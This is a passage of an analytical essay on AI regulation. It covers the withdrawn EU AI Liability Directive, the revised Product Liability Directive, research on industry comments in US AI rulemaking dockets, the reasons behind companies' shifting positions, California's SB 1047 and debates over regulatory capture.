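In 2022, the Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove. In February 2025, it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* (2025) notes that the technology industry had been pushing for simpler rules. Industry representatives said the decision could "clean up the patchwork of AI regulation", according to ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*.

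The patchwork argument has some merit, because a company could have faced the AI Act, a new product liability law and the AI Liability Directive over one faulty system. But without the directive, fault-based claims depend on the separate laws of 27 member states, which is also a patchwork. Axel Voss, the lawmaker leading the Parliament's work on the directive, told Euronews that withdrawal would mean "legal uncertainty". He had started asking industry for its views on the proposal that month.

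Supporters of the directive blamed its withdrawal on pressure from technology companies. A Commission official told a parliamentary committee that the main reason was the difficulty of the proposal itself, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* (2025). US pressure may also have contributed, since Vice President Vance had just criticised European AI rules in Paris, but Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says the proposal's prospects were already poor. Some lawmakers and governments tried to save it, but the Commission confirmed the formal withdrawal that July (Kroet, *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*, 2025).

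### What a claimant must prove

The EU did adopt the revised Product Liability Directive in October 2024. Like the 2022 proposal, it covers software, including AI, and keeps liability strict. It applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", and the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved the start a day earlier. Products placed on the market before then stay under the 1985 rules.

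Under European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a claimant must prove three things:

1. **Damage.** The law covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data. It excludes property used only for work, and any data used for work, even if the owner also uses the data privately.
2. **A defect.** The product was less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.
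3. **Causation.** The defect caused the damage.

Suppose an insulin pump controlled by AI gives its owner the wrong dose and puts her in hospital. She can easily prove the injury, but the evidence of a defect is inside the software. If she presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the pump was defective. If the manufacturer instead hands over thousands of pages that even experts struggle to interpret, the court may presume a defect once she shows that one was likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption.

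This is a compromise on the burden of proof that Google defended in 2021. Google did not succeed with its proposal to treat software as only a "quasi-product". A company also can't exclude this liability in its contracts, as the law firm Reed Smith points out, and failing to supply security updates can make a product defective.

Courts will also presume a defect if a product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The Omnibus delays the AI Act's high-risk requirements until August 2028, so until then the pump's owner can rely on a breach of medical device rules but not on a breach of the Act's high-risk requirements.

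The Directive still does not cover purely financial losses such as the $15,000 deposit in the refused-loan example. It also compensates only people, not organisations, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The hospital that lost $5 million in a cyberattack could not claim under it, although patients injured as a result might. Those patients would have to persuade a court that a general-purpose model was defective because a criminal could remove its safeguards.

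## What the comments contained and what agencies did with them

Reading individual comments shows what companies asked for. But the US dockets alone hold thousands of submissions, so reading them one at a time is a poor way to learn how much evidence companies gave officials or whether officials acted on it. Several research teams have tried to measure both.

### Information capture

Companies might win regulatory arguments by supplying most of the information. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner called this "information capture" in 2010. Tran and colleagues summarise the idea as well-resourced participants submitting so much technical material that they gain an advantage in rulemaking. Suppose an agency has four people to read comments on a safety rule, and one company sends 900 pages of test data. Neither the staff nor a small charity that disagrees with the company has time to check it all,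 so the company's account may stand even if it contains mistakes.

AI seems a likely case, since developers know more than officials about how their models behave. Tran and colleagues tested the idea by counting the sources cited in 2,664 comments from 40 dockets, each of which had led to a government response such as a report or guidance. They had excluded very short comments and mass campaigns. *Lost in the Flood*, by Balla, Beck and colleagues, had found that agencies usually reply to mass campaigns but that the content of rules shows little consistency with what the campaigns request.

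The researchers used a language model to extract the citations and tested its accuracy on about 100 comments they had labelled by hand. They then sorted 26,540 citations into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. Slightly more than half were websites.

### Citations at equal length

A comment twice as long as another contained about 2.4 times as many citations, so a fair comparison between kinds of commenters has to account for length. The table shows how many citations the researchers' statistical model predicts for a comment of typical length from each kind.

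| Commenter | Citations | Compared with business |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 2.5 | 0.6 times |
| Business | 4.0 | — |
| Trade association or coalition | 6.7 | 1.7 times |
| Government body | 8.6 | 2.2 times |
| Civil society organisation | 9.3 | 2.3 times |
| University | 9.6 | 2.4 times |

The differences among the last four groups are not statistically significant, but each clearly cited more than businesses did. Universities cited research at about eight times the business rate. Businesses also cited about six websites for every research article.

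Trade associations cited roughly as much research as businesses did, but more than three times as many legal sources and more than twice as many government documents. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which firms write informally and their associations argue in the legal terms that agencies use. The US Chamber of Commerce's comments, which repeatedly referred to existing law, fit this pattern.

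Businesses' comments contained less technical material than those of other commenters. Tran and colleagues therefore found little support for the view that public comments alone let industry gain control by overwhelming officials with information. They also note that companies often call for "evidence-based policymaking" while supplying less documented evidence than their critics.

Comparing comments at equal length leaves out volume, which is the concern behind information capture. If businesses sent more comments, or longer ones, officials might still receive most of their material from industry. Businesses did send the most comments, 709 of the 2,664, but they were not the main source of published research. The researchers counted 748 research works in business comments, compared with 1,302 in those from civil society and 1,146 in those from universities.

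More seriously, a citation count can't measure what only the developers know, so they could have a large information advantage and still cite very little. Anthropic's 2025 warning about its newest model and biological weapons was among the most important pieces of information in the Action Plan docket, and it came from the company's own tests. A count of sources would give it no more weight than a link to a news story. The website category also hides some of this material because it groups technical reports on companies' own sites with blog posts and journalism.

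OSTP's length limits also discouraged commenters from flooding its dockets with long submissions. Commenters had little to gain from doing so anyway, since a request for information produces no rule to challenge in court. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research on rulemaking in which organised interests submitted massive comments that seemed aimed at "packing the record" for later lawsuits. The AI dockets may look different because less was at stake, and companies might behave differently if an agency proposed binding rules for their models.

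### Citing one's own work

Tran and colleagues also counted how often commenters cited material from their own organisations. Self-citation can be reasonable. For example, OpenAI's evidence to NTIA on GPT-4 and biological threats came from its own study, and few outsiders could have run a similar one. But an official who reads only such studies has to trust that the company designed and reported them fairly.

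Tran and colleagues found no reliable difference between types of commenter in how much they cited themselves. They had expected businesses to do so the most, because a study of public health consultations had found that the food industry did. More than half of all commenters cited themselves at least once, and 38 of them, the top 5%, made 55% of the self-citations. The 38 comprised 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations or coalitions. The researchers conclude that any risk of information capture through comments comes from a small set of organisations that keep submitting their own evidence, rather than from industry as a whole.

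When businesses cited research by their own staff, about 64% of it consisted of preprints (papers posted publicly before peer review), compared with 49% for civil society and 39% for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations, so the true share could plausibly be from 55% to 72%. The researchers present the pattern as a subject for further study.

Preprints are also normal in AI research. They made up 42% of all research citations, and the share did not differ reliably between types of commenter. Of the 921 distinct preprints commenters cited, 401 later appeared in a peer-reviewed publication. The business figure is therefore weak evidence that companies cite bad research, but it does mean that officials often saw company findings before they had passed peer review.

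In Tran and colleagues' data, 40% of the works universities cited were their own research, compared with 16% for businesses, although the paper's discussion says that business commenters most often refer to their own research. Some of that gap probably comes from the method, which counts a paper as a self-citation if any of its authors works at the commenter's institution. A law professor who cites a computer scientist at the same university would count as citing herself, even if the two had never met.

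### Advocates and honest brokers

The researchers interpret these results using two roles described by the political scientist Roger Pielke. An "issue advocate" uses evidence to narrow the choice to one policy, while an "honest broker" sets out a wider range of options. They treat businesses as issue advocates and civil society organisations, which cited every type of source more often, as closer to honest brokers.

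The citations can't support that strong a conclusion, because the study did not record which policies a comment favoured or why it cited a source. A campaign group could cite forty papers that all support the ban it wants and still look like an honest broker by this measure. Tran and colleagues partly acknowledge this, describing their counts as indicators of a comment's capacity to broaden the evidence rather than direct measures of anyone's role.

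They also can't show whether a citation persuaded anyone. Many of the dockets have not led to a regulation, so there is no outcome to compare with the comments. The sample may be narrower than it appears. One of the main statistical models covers all 2,664 comments but lists only 26 dockets, and the researchers left out every docket that had received no government response.

### Topics in the AI Action Plan

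In *Whose Voice Counts?*, Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026) used topic modelling to compare the responses to OSTP's request with the outcome, the AI Action Plan of July 2025. Topic modelling software finds groups of words that tend to occur together, such as "grid", "power" and "permits", and estimates how much of each document belongs to each group. Researchers can use these estimates to see which commenters wrote about the same subjects as the government.

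One analysis of the comments found that individuals were strongly concerned about AI's effect on their lives, while other groups were more concerned with how AI develops. The plan mainly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development, and reflected individuals' concerns less.

This agrees with the simpler evidence that the plan left out copyright, the main subject of individuals' comments. But the plan could cover the same topic as a comment without adopting its position. OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote about testing, but only Anthropic suggested a legal duty to test. The plan covered testing without imposing that duty, so its substance matched only OpenAI's comment. The Harvard study by Carvão and colleagues classified commenters' general outlooks, which doesn't establish what the government took from them either.

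One possible reason agencies neglect individuals' comments is that they are too scattered to use. *DOCKET* (2026), which develops a test for AI tools that analyse rulemaking comments, found that 63% of industry's comments focused on economic costs and benefits, while individuals' comments covered many concerns. That doesn't explain why individuals' comments were neglected in the Action Plan, because nearly all the individuals who responded wrote about the same subject.

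Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute said the plan was "written by and for tech billionaires". Karakanta and colleagues' topic comparison is consistent with that charge but doesn't establish it, because the results would look much the same if officials had chosen their priorities before reading any comments.

### Whether governments explained themselves

Aaronson (2025), in *Talking to a Brick Wall*, examined NTIA's 2024 docket on open model weights. NTIA asked 52 questions, counting sub-questions, and most commenters concentrated on one or two. According to Aaronson, the agency did little to reach people without a direct stake in the subject, and its final report gave no details of the public response.

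If so, NTIA was less open about that docket than about the one on AI accountability. NTIA had named many commenters and described their positions in its March 2024 report on accountability.

In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared the same NTIA docket with consultations in Australia and Colombia. They counted 326 comments in the American docket, including 241 from individuals and 39 from firms and trade associations. Colombia received 73 responses to a draft AI roadmap in a consultation that lasted just over a week. Australia received 510 submissions on a discussion paper and also held roundtables and an online town hall.

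Colombia published its final roadmap six days after comments closed. The comments included one from an academic who praised the draft. The science ministry said that citizens' suggestions had improved the document and told Moreno by email that staff had analysed them carefully. Aaronson and Moreno found that the final version kept the draft's structure and content and did not identify any changes based on the consultation.

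The Australian government published a response that linked public concerns to measures. For example, after submissions called for specialised oversight, it set up a temporary expert group to design guardrails for AI. Aaronson and Moreno nevertheless conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. That seems harsh on Australia, whose officials at least explained how the comments had affected their plans, although an explanation written afterwards does not prove that the comments changed those plans.

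Giving the comments more weight would not always have brought agencies closer to public opinion. Most respondents to NTIA supported open-source AI, but in a 2023 YouGov poll that Aaronson cites, 47% of people opposed "open sourcing powerful AI models" and 23% supported it. Commenters choose to take part, so their views may differ from the general public's.

### Citations without changes

In a 2026 study summarised by Tran and colleagues, Alexander Love compared the proposed and final text of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two thirds of cases where an agency cited a public comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups.

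Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record that will survive a court challenge, while keeping their freedom to decide. The law encourages this, because the duty to respond that Levin traces doesn't require an agency to agree. An agency that answers an objection carefully without acting on it is safer from legal challenge than one that doesn't respond. A company named in the published explanation of a rule therefore can't assume that the agency adopted its position.

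Susan Webb Yackee and her colleagues had earlier found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. That finding and Love's can both be true if large companies make so many requests that they account for many of both the rejections and the successes.

Even when an agency revises a rule's text, the comments may not be the reason. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, split 36 US Environmental Protection Agency rulemakings into separate obligations, such as deadlines, thresholds and reporting duties, and matched them with about 70,000 comments. Most of the revisions affected obligations that no commenter had addressed. Officials may have revised those for their own reasons, or after conversations that were not recorded in the docket. Within a single rule, neither the number of comments on an obligation nor the type of commenter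 was clearly linked to how the obligation changed.

These studies cover environmental rules and federal rules in general. Most AI dockets are requests for information (RFIs), which have no draft to compare with a final text. If agencies often cite a comment they were required to consider and still leave the rule unchanged, there is even less reason to assume that a comment on an RFI had an effect.

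### A match without proof of influence

Meta argued against restrictions on open-weight models, and four months later NTIA advised the government not to impose any for the time being. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued that agreement between a rule and one group's preferences does not by itself establish regulatory capture, and the same caution applies to NTIA's advice.

Meta may have persuaded NTIA, but most other commenters also supported open models, so a university or the many individuals who wrote in may have persuaded it instead. NTIA may also have reached the same conclusion without any comments, since even the companies that sold access to closed models were not alarmed by the open models of the time. The report is consistent with all of these explanations. Choosing between them would require knowing what NTIA planned before the docket opened, and it had published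 no draft.

Successive drafts provide better evidence of whether comments had an effect. Microsoft objected to the early forecasts required by the third draft of the EU's Code of Practice, and the drafters later removed them. Other companies may have objected too, and the drafters may have had their own doubts.

Comparing a draft with the final rule can also overstate a comment's influence. An article from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, says agencies may "over-propose", asking for more than they want so that they can appear responsive later. For example, CCIA asked for one or two reports a year on large training runs, instead of the quarterly reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security had proposed. If officials had wanted two a year from the beginning and had proposed four to leave room for a concession, a final rule requiring two would have matched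 CCIA's request even though the comment made no difference. There is no evidence that the bureau planned this.

Comparing requests with final texts can also miss influence, because commenters may persuade an agency to abandon an idea. *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes a study of US securities regulation in which small investors seemed to influence "what does not happen more than what does". The researchers think this is because dropping a disputed provision is often easier, and legally safer, than rewriting it. The R Street Institute's objections may likewise have helped keep licences for AI models out of NTIA's 2024 accountability recommendations, but NTIA may never have seriously considered the idea.

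## What drove the changes

From 2016 to 2024, the large developers wrote more and more openly about catastrophic risk. Between 2023 and 2025, most of them also stopped asking for binding rules to control it. Their views on liability hardly changed, and they usually wanted responsibility to fall on whoever used their models. These three patterns may have different causes.

Six explanations are plausible, and each makes a different prediction:

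- New companies, chiefly OpenAI and Anthropic, joined the dockets. If they account for the change, the older companies' comments should have stayed roughly the same.
- Agencies asked different questions. Positions should then follow the wording of each request, and stay put when two requests ask the same thing.
- Models became more capable, and tests produced evidence of danger. Concern about catastrophe and support for testing should then rise together.
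- Companies followed their commercial interests. Those with similar businesses, such as selling closed models or supplying the government, should then take similar positions.
- Binding laws came closer in Europe and in US states. Companies should then object more, and in more detail, to a bill or a draft code than to a general request for views.
- Presidents changed. Positions should then shift after January 2017, January 2021 and January 2025.

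### Google, Microsoft and IBM since 2016

Google, Microsoft and IBM were already large companies when the first docket opened, so the arrival of new companies can't directly explain changes in what they wrote. The table also includes positions from Google's 2019 white paper and IBM's statements to Congress in 2017 and 2023. A dash marks a question without a confirmed position.

| Company and years | Catastrophic risk | Who should test | Who should pay |
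|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2016–2021 | Accidents, and large-scale harm from a few uses; "unfounded fears" in 2021 | Mostly developers, under voluntary standards | The organisation using AI |
| Google, 2023–2024 | "Extreme risks" from future models | Independent assessors for high-risk systems; danger thresholds not set "by labs alone" | Usually the company nearest the final use |
| Google, 2025–2026 | Weapons and cyberattacks | Government, through voluntary evaluations | Whoever controls each step, but not developers for misuse |
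| Microsoft, 2016–2019 | Great power in few hands, but no catastrophe | Developers, with phased testing and process standards | Left to existing law |
| Microsoft, 2023–2024 | Highly capable models needing special rules | Licensed developers in 2023; voluntary frameworks in 2024 | — |
| Microsoft, 2025–2026 | Threats from hostile states | Voluntary frameworks, with a well-funded NIST | — |
| IBM, 2017–2019 | Automated hacking, but also "fear-mongering" | Developers, with better shared benchmarks | — |
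| IBM, 2023–2024 | "Hype" that had caused confusion | Companies, through impact assessments | — |
| IBM, 2025 | Mainly harmful decisions about individuals | Companies, through voluntary impact assessments | Duties divided between developers and deployers |

New commenters do not fully explain the shift, because Google's own comments also changed considerably. IBM's changed much less. It was sceptical of talk about catastrophe in both 2017 and 2023, so the subject came up more often in the 2023 docket partly because Anthropic had joined it. New companies may also have influenced older ones, since Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, called for licensing in the same docket as OpenAI.

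The wording of the questions explains part of Google's change between 2021 and 2024. It explains less of Microsoft's shift from wanting licences in 2023 to wanting voluntary frameworks in March 2024, when NTIA's questions also covered regulation.

Growing capabilities explain which dangers companies named, but not who they wanted to handle them. Google wrote about weapons and cyberattacks after it started testing whether its models could help with either. But it asked the government for less in 2025 than in 2024, even though models had become more capable.

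Commercial position predicted tone fairly well in 2025. Carvão and colleagues found a split between responsible AI advocates, which were largely traditional suppliers of business technology, and accelerationists, which were largely frontier laboratories and internet platforms. (Carvão is a former IBM executive, and the study places IBM in the first, more flattering group.) But a company's business changes slowly, so commercial position is less useful for explaining quick changes in tone. Microsoft's business was much the same in March 2024 as in the summer of 2023, when it was asking for licences.

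The timing is also evidence against changes of administration as the main cause, because Microsoft and OpenAI had both stopped asking for licences by March 2024, ten months before President Trump returned to office.

### Washington and Brussels in 2025

In March 2025, Microsoft recommended that OSTP rely on existing law, voluntary frameworks and NIST. In February and April, it sent the German economy ministry its papers on drafts of the EU's Code of Practice. In those papers, it argued about who could examine a model before release, how much access examiners should have, and when a developer should report to officials.

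Microsoft wanted outside testing to be optional in both places. But in Europe it had to say when testing would be reasonable, and it named three conditions. That summer it signed the final Code, although the Code generally requires outside evaluation.

Google's positions look further apart. It told OSTP that governments should generally not put "regulatory checkpoints" on the development of models. A few months later it signed the Code, which requires a decision on a model's risks before release. Google may have found this acceptable because the Code leaves that decision to the developer.

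Companies were selling the same models in Europe and the United States, so growing capabilities can't explain the difference, and neither can new commenters. The comparison suggests that binding law and the wording of the request mattered, but it can't separate their effects. The Code's drafters had to be precise because developers would use the Code to show they complied with a law. OSTP asked for ideas because it was not proposing any duty. The politics also differed, because OSTP worked for a president who had promised to remove barriers to AI.

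A better test would keep the country and the president the same and change only whether the rules were binding. California nearly provided one in 2024.

### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the most advanced models to adopt safety and security protocols against critical harms, such as those from chemical or nuclear weapons. The state's attorney general and a new Board of Frontier Models would have helped enforce it. Lawmakers debated the bill during the Biden administration, in the same months that developers commented on federal guidance about misuse. The governor later vetoed it.

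OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on August 21. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, supported the aim of deploying frontier models safely, but wrote that rules for them should "be shaped and implemented at the federal level". He argued that weapons risks are a matter of national security, that federal agencies have the relevant expertise, and that states competing for the same few specialists would spread them too thin. He also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California. He thought states could deal with issues such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

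Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is nearly right, since Kwon objected to state bodies enforcing the rules but did not call any of the required safety measures unworkable.

The three bills Kwon endorsed in Congress were much less demanding than the state bill. He described them as backing the US AI Safety Institute, widening access to AI research resources and supporting AI education. As he described them, none would have required a developer to test a model. OpenAI had been open to federal licences a year earlier, so it could have opposed the state bill and asked Congress for an equivalent duty. Kwon expressed support for federal regulation in general but did not propose such a duty or discuss liability.

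Anthropic instead bargained over the bill, which would have bound Anthropic itself. In its earlier letter, it called the bill's core aims "worthy" and proposed a list of amendments, but did not support the bill as it stood. Lawmakers accepted many of the amendments and rejected many others. On the same day as Kwon's letter, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain and still found parts of the bill concerning.

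Meta objected to both the safety duties and the liability in the bill. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, accused lawmakers of "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. His point had some merit, since Anthropic had called existing tests an incomplete patchwork in 2023. He also thought the bill put unrealistic obligations on open-source providers. Government Technology reports that Meta called the obligations on developers "disproportionate" because developers might have to answer for what other people did with their models.

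Google warned that a California AI bill would make the state "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to Local News Matters. A Reuters report carried by ThePrint attributes a similar warning to Meta. The bill also protected employees who reported dangers, but Google, Meta and Microsoft said little about those protections in their lengthy letters, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). The companies could have supported the protections while opposing the rest of the bill.

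Trade associations concentrated on liability. In a joint letter asking Newsom to veto the bill, CCIA (2024) and its allies described something close to strict liability. They argued that a developer would be liable for harm from any model that someone else built from the developer's, "regardless of the acts of intervening third parties", such as a stranger who trains the model further on weapons data that the developer never used. Nathan Calvin, whose organisation sponsored the bill, described something closer to a fault-based rule. He told Government Technology that a company should take responsibility if it imposed a severe risk on the public "without good justification".

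Others asked California to wait. In May 2024, SIIA and its allies wanted NIST to finish its work before lawmakers considered safety protocols (SIIA, 2024). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the requirements "premature" and said they would duplicate federal efforts. Those efforts were then mainly voluntary guidance and disclosure requirements, neither of which obliged developers to make their models safer.

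The letters are strong evidence that the prospect of binding law drove the changes. In March 2024 OpenAI told NTIA that developers of the most expensive models should assess catastrophic risk before release. Five months later it opposed a bill that would have imposed safety duties on those developers. The same US president was in office and OpenAI's business had hardly changed, but the bill would have made the duties enforceable.

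While Biden was president, OpenAI had already made the arguments about national security and a "patchwork" of state laws that it repeated in 2025. This weakens the case that changes of administration drove the shift in industry positions.

Meta's commercial position explains its letter well, because a company that gives away its model weights can't control what others build with them. OpenAI and Anthropic both sold access to closed models, so commercial position does not explain why they disagreed.

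State law also explains the timing of the requests for liability protection better than European law does. The European Commission listed its AI Liability Directive for withdrawal on February 11, 2025 (Verfassungsblog, 2025). A month later, when the directive had become less likely to pass, OpenAI asked the US government for protection from liability and blamed state rules for the uncertainty.

### One president, two policies

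President Trump's return to office affected what companies wrote. In 2025 they quoted his vice president, praised his aims, and made requests that mostly suited both. But his administration later changed course without an election.

When the AI Safety Institute was renamed in June 2025 to remove the word "safety", Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of censorship and regulations "used under the guise of national security". Less than a year later, the renamed centre was preparing to review AI models. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes the new mood as something like "a mild panic" and reports that the National Security Agency was using a new model to look for vulnerabilities in Microsoft products.

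Evidence of danger apparently changed officials' positions while the politics stayed the same. The dockets don't show whether it also changed companies' positions, because industry filed its main comments on AI agents in March 2026, before officials changed theirs. Company leaders' public statements that September suggest that it did.

### The case for regulatory capture

Some researchers think the companies' comments are part of a larger effort to control regulation. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues) defines regulatory capture as a policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. By this definition, a good policy that a company persuaded an agency to adopt is not capture, nor is a bad policy that officials devised without industry influence.

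Much of this influence leaves no public record, so Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts came from government, research and civil society, and none worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. The researchers showed them a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most.

Comment dockets were a minor concern for the experts interviewed. Information overload came up in only one of the 17 interviews, where the example was the many industry comments on NIST's risk framework. That fits what Tran and colleagues later found. The experts worried more about agenda-setting (15 interviews) and advocacy such as private meetings and dinners (13). Agenda-setting means influencing which problems and remedies officials consider. A developer can do this by publishing its own safety policy, which lawmakers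 may then use as their starting point.

The interviews also suggest how a company can sound more open to regulation than the trade associations that lobby for it. Interviewees said that these associations generally oppose rules for general-purpose AI and that the largest members may have the most control over the associations. Officials may then mistake a few companies' view for an industry consensus.

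Interview counts measure how many experts mentioned a channel, not how much it changed policy. Most of the experts did not think US policy already amounted to capture, though many were uneasy about industry's influence. The interviews took place a year before the Action Plan docket.

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, offer a more specific account of how support for testing can lead away from binding rules. Theirs is a conceptual argument, based on what companies have written, and it describes a loop:

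1. Companies present their evaluations as rigorous enough to decide when a model needs more safeguards.
2. They also say that the science of evaluation is young, so lawmakers should not fix requirements yet.
3. Companies, universities and governments do more research. This makes the evaluations look more rigorous and strengthens the case for leaving decisions to developers.

Yew and Judge quote OpenAI's 2023 comment to NTIA, which called evaluation practices "nascent". They also quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wrote about SB 1047 that the immaturity of the science "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". From Europe, they cite Google's 2021 response to the EU's draft AI Act. Google argued that privacy-protecting techniques deserved priority, and that using them would make it hard to give officials direct access to data sets or to show that the data met the law's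 requirements.

The loop fits the move from licences to voluntary testing well. But a company may call the tests immature because they really are immature, and Amodei also saw a benefit in pushing companies to develop the science. One way to tell caution from delay is to look at what each company wanted to happen before testing became compulsory. In 2023, Anthropic wanted the government to fund a field of outside testers and then require companies to use them. In 2024, Meta wanted to wait until experts agreed on how to measure the risks, which might never happen.

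The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* argues that SB 1047 revealed the industry's real position. It says companies had persuaded the government to let them lead on regulation, and then large parts of the industry "pulled out the rug" when California proposed a narrow binding law. That account fits OpenAI's record better than Anthropic's. Meta was more consistent than the paper implies, since it had already opposed compulsory tests in its March 2024 comment to NTIA.

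In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture, including lobbying, disregarding existing laws and hyping technology. They looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles, 25 from their own collection and 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits, and found 249 instances. The most frequent justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, in 16 articles, and that it is red tape, in 15. Both are also common in the industry's comments from 2025.

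Birhane and colleagues' totals depend heavily on which articles they read. They found lobbying in 40% of the articles from their own collection but only 3% of those from Reuters. Two people labelled each article, and before discussing their answers they agreed exactly on 21 articles and not at all on 35. The method also counts arguments without judging whether they are correct, so a company's claim that a rule would slow innovation adds to the total even if the claim is true. The researchers state that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

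### Whether companies meant what they wrote

The main reply to the capture account is that some companies may believe what they say about the risks. One person Wei and colleagues interviewed thought some companies were fully committed to protecting public health and safety. Another suggested a mixed motive, with a large company asking for rules that match what it already does so that competitors have to spend as much.

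Critics of the 2023 licence proposals suspected a plan to shut out smaller rivals. The use of AI policy to affect competition came up in only three of the 17 interviews, and two of the experts who discussed it doubted that it was happening. One said that such barriers don't matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

Companies' actions are better evidence of their sincerity than their writing. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked 16 companies against promises they had made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024, such as testing models with outsiders and protecting model weights from theft. They divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company using evidence it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple,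 which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest, at 13%. The average score for protecting weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had made public, and companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret, so a low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. IBM and Meta both scored zero on protecting model weights, but both also support releasing them. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, so turning the promises into law would probably have burdened them less than other signatories and given them an advantage. A member that asks for binding rules may sincerely support them, or it may want to make competitors match what it already does.

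A company's request for regulation is more convincing when it could hurt the company. OpenAI's 2023 licence proposal would not have applied to GPT-4. Anthropic took a greater risk in 2025, when it reported worrying test results from its newest model and, in the same letter, suggested making testing compulsory if evidence of critical risks emerged.
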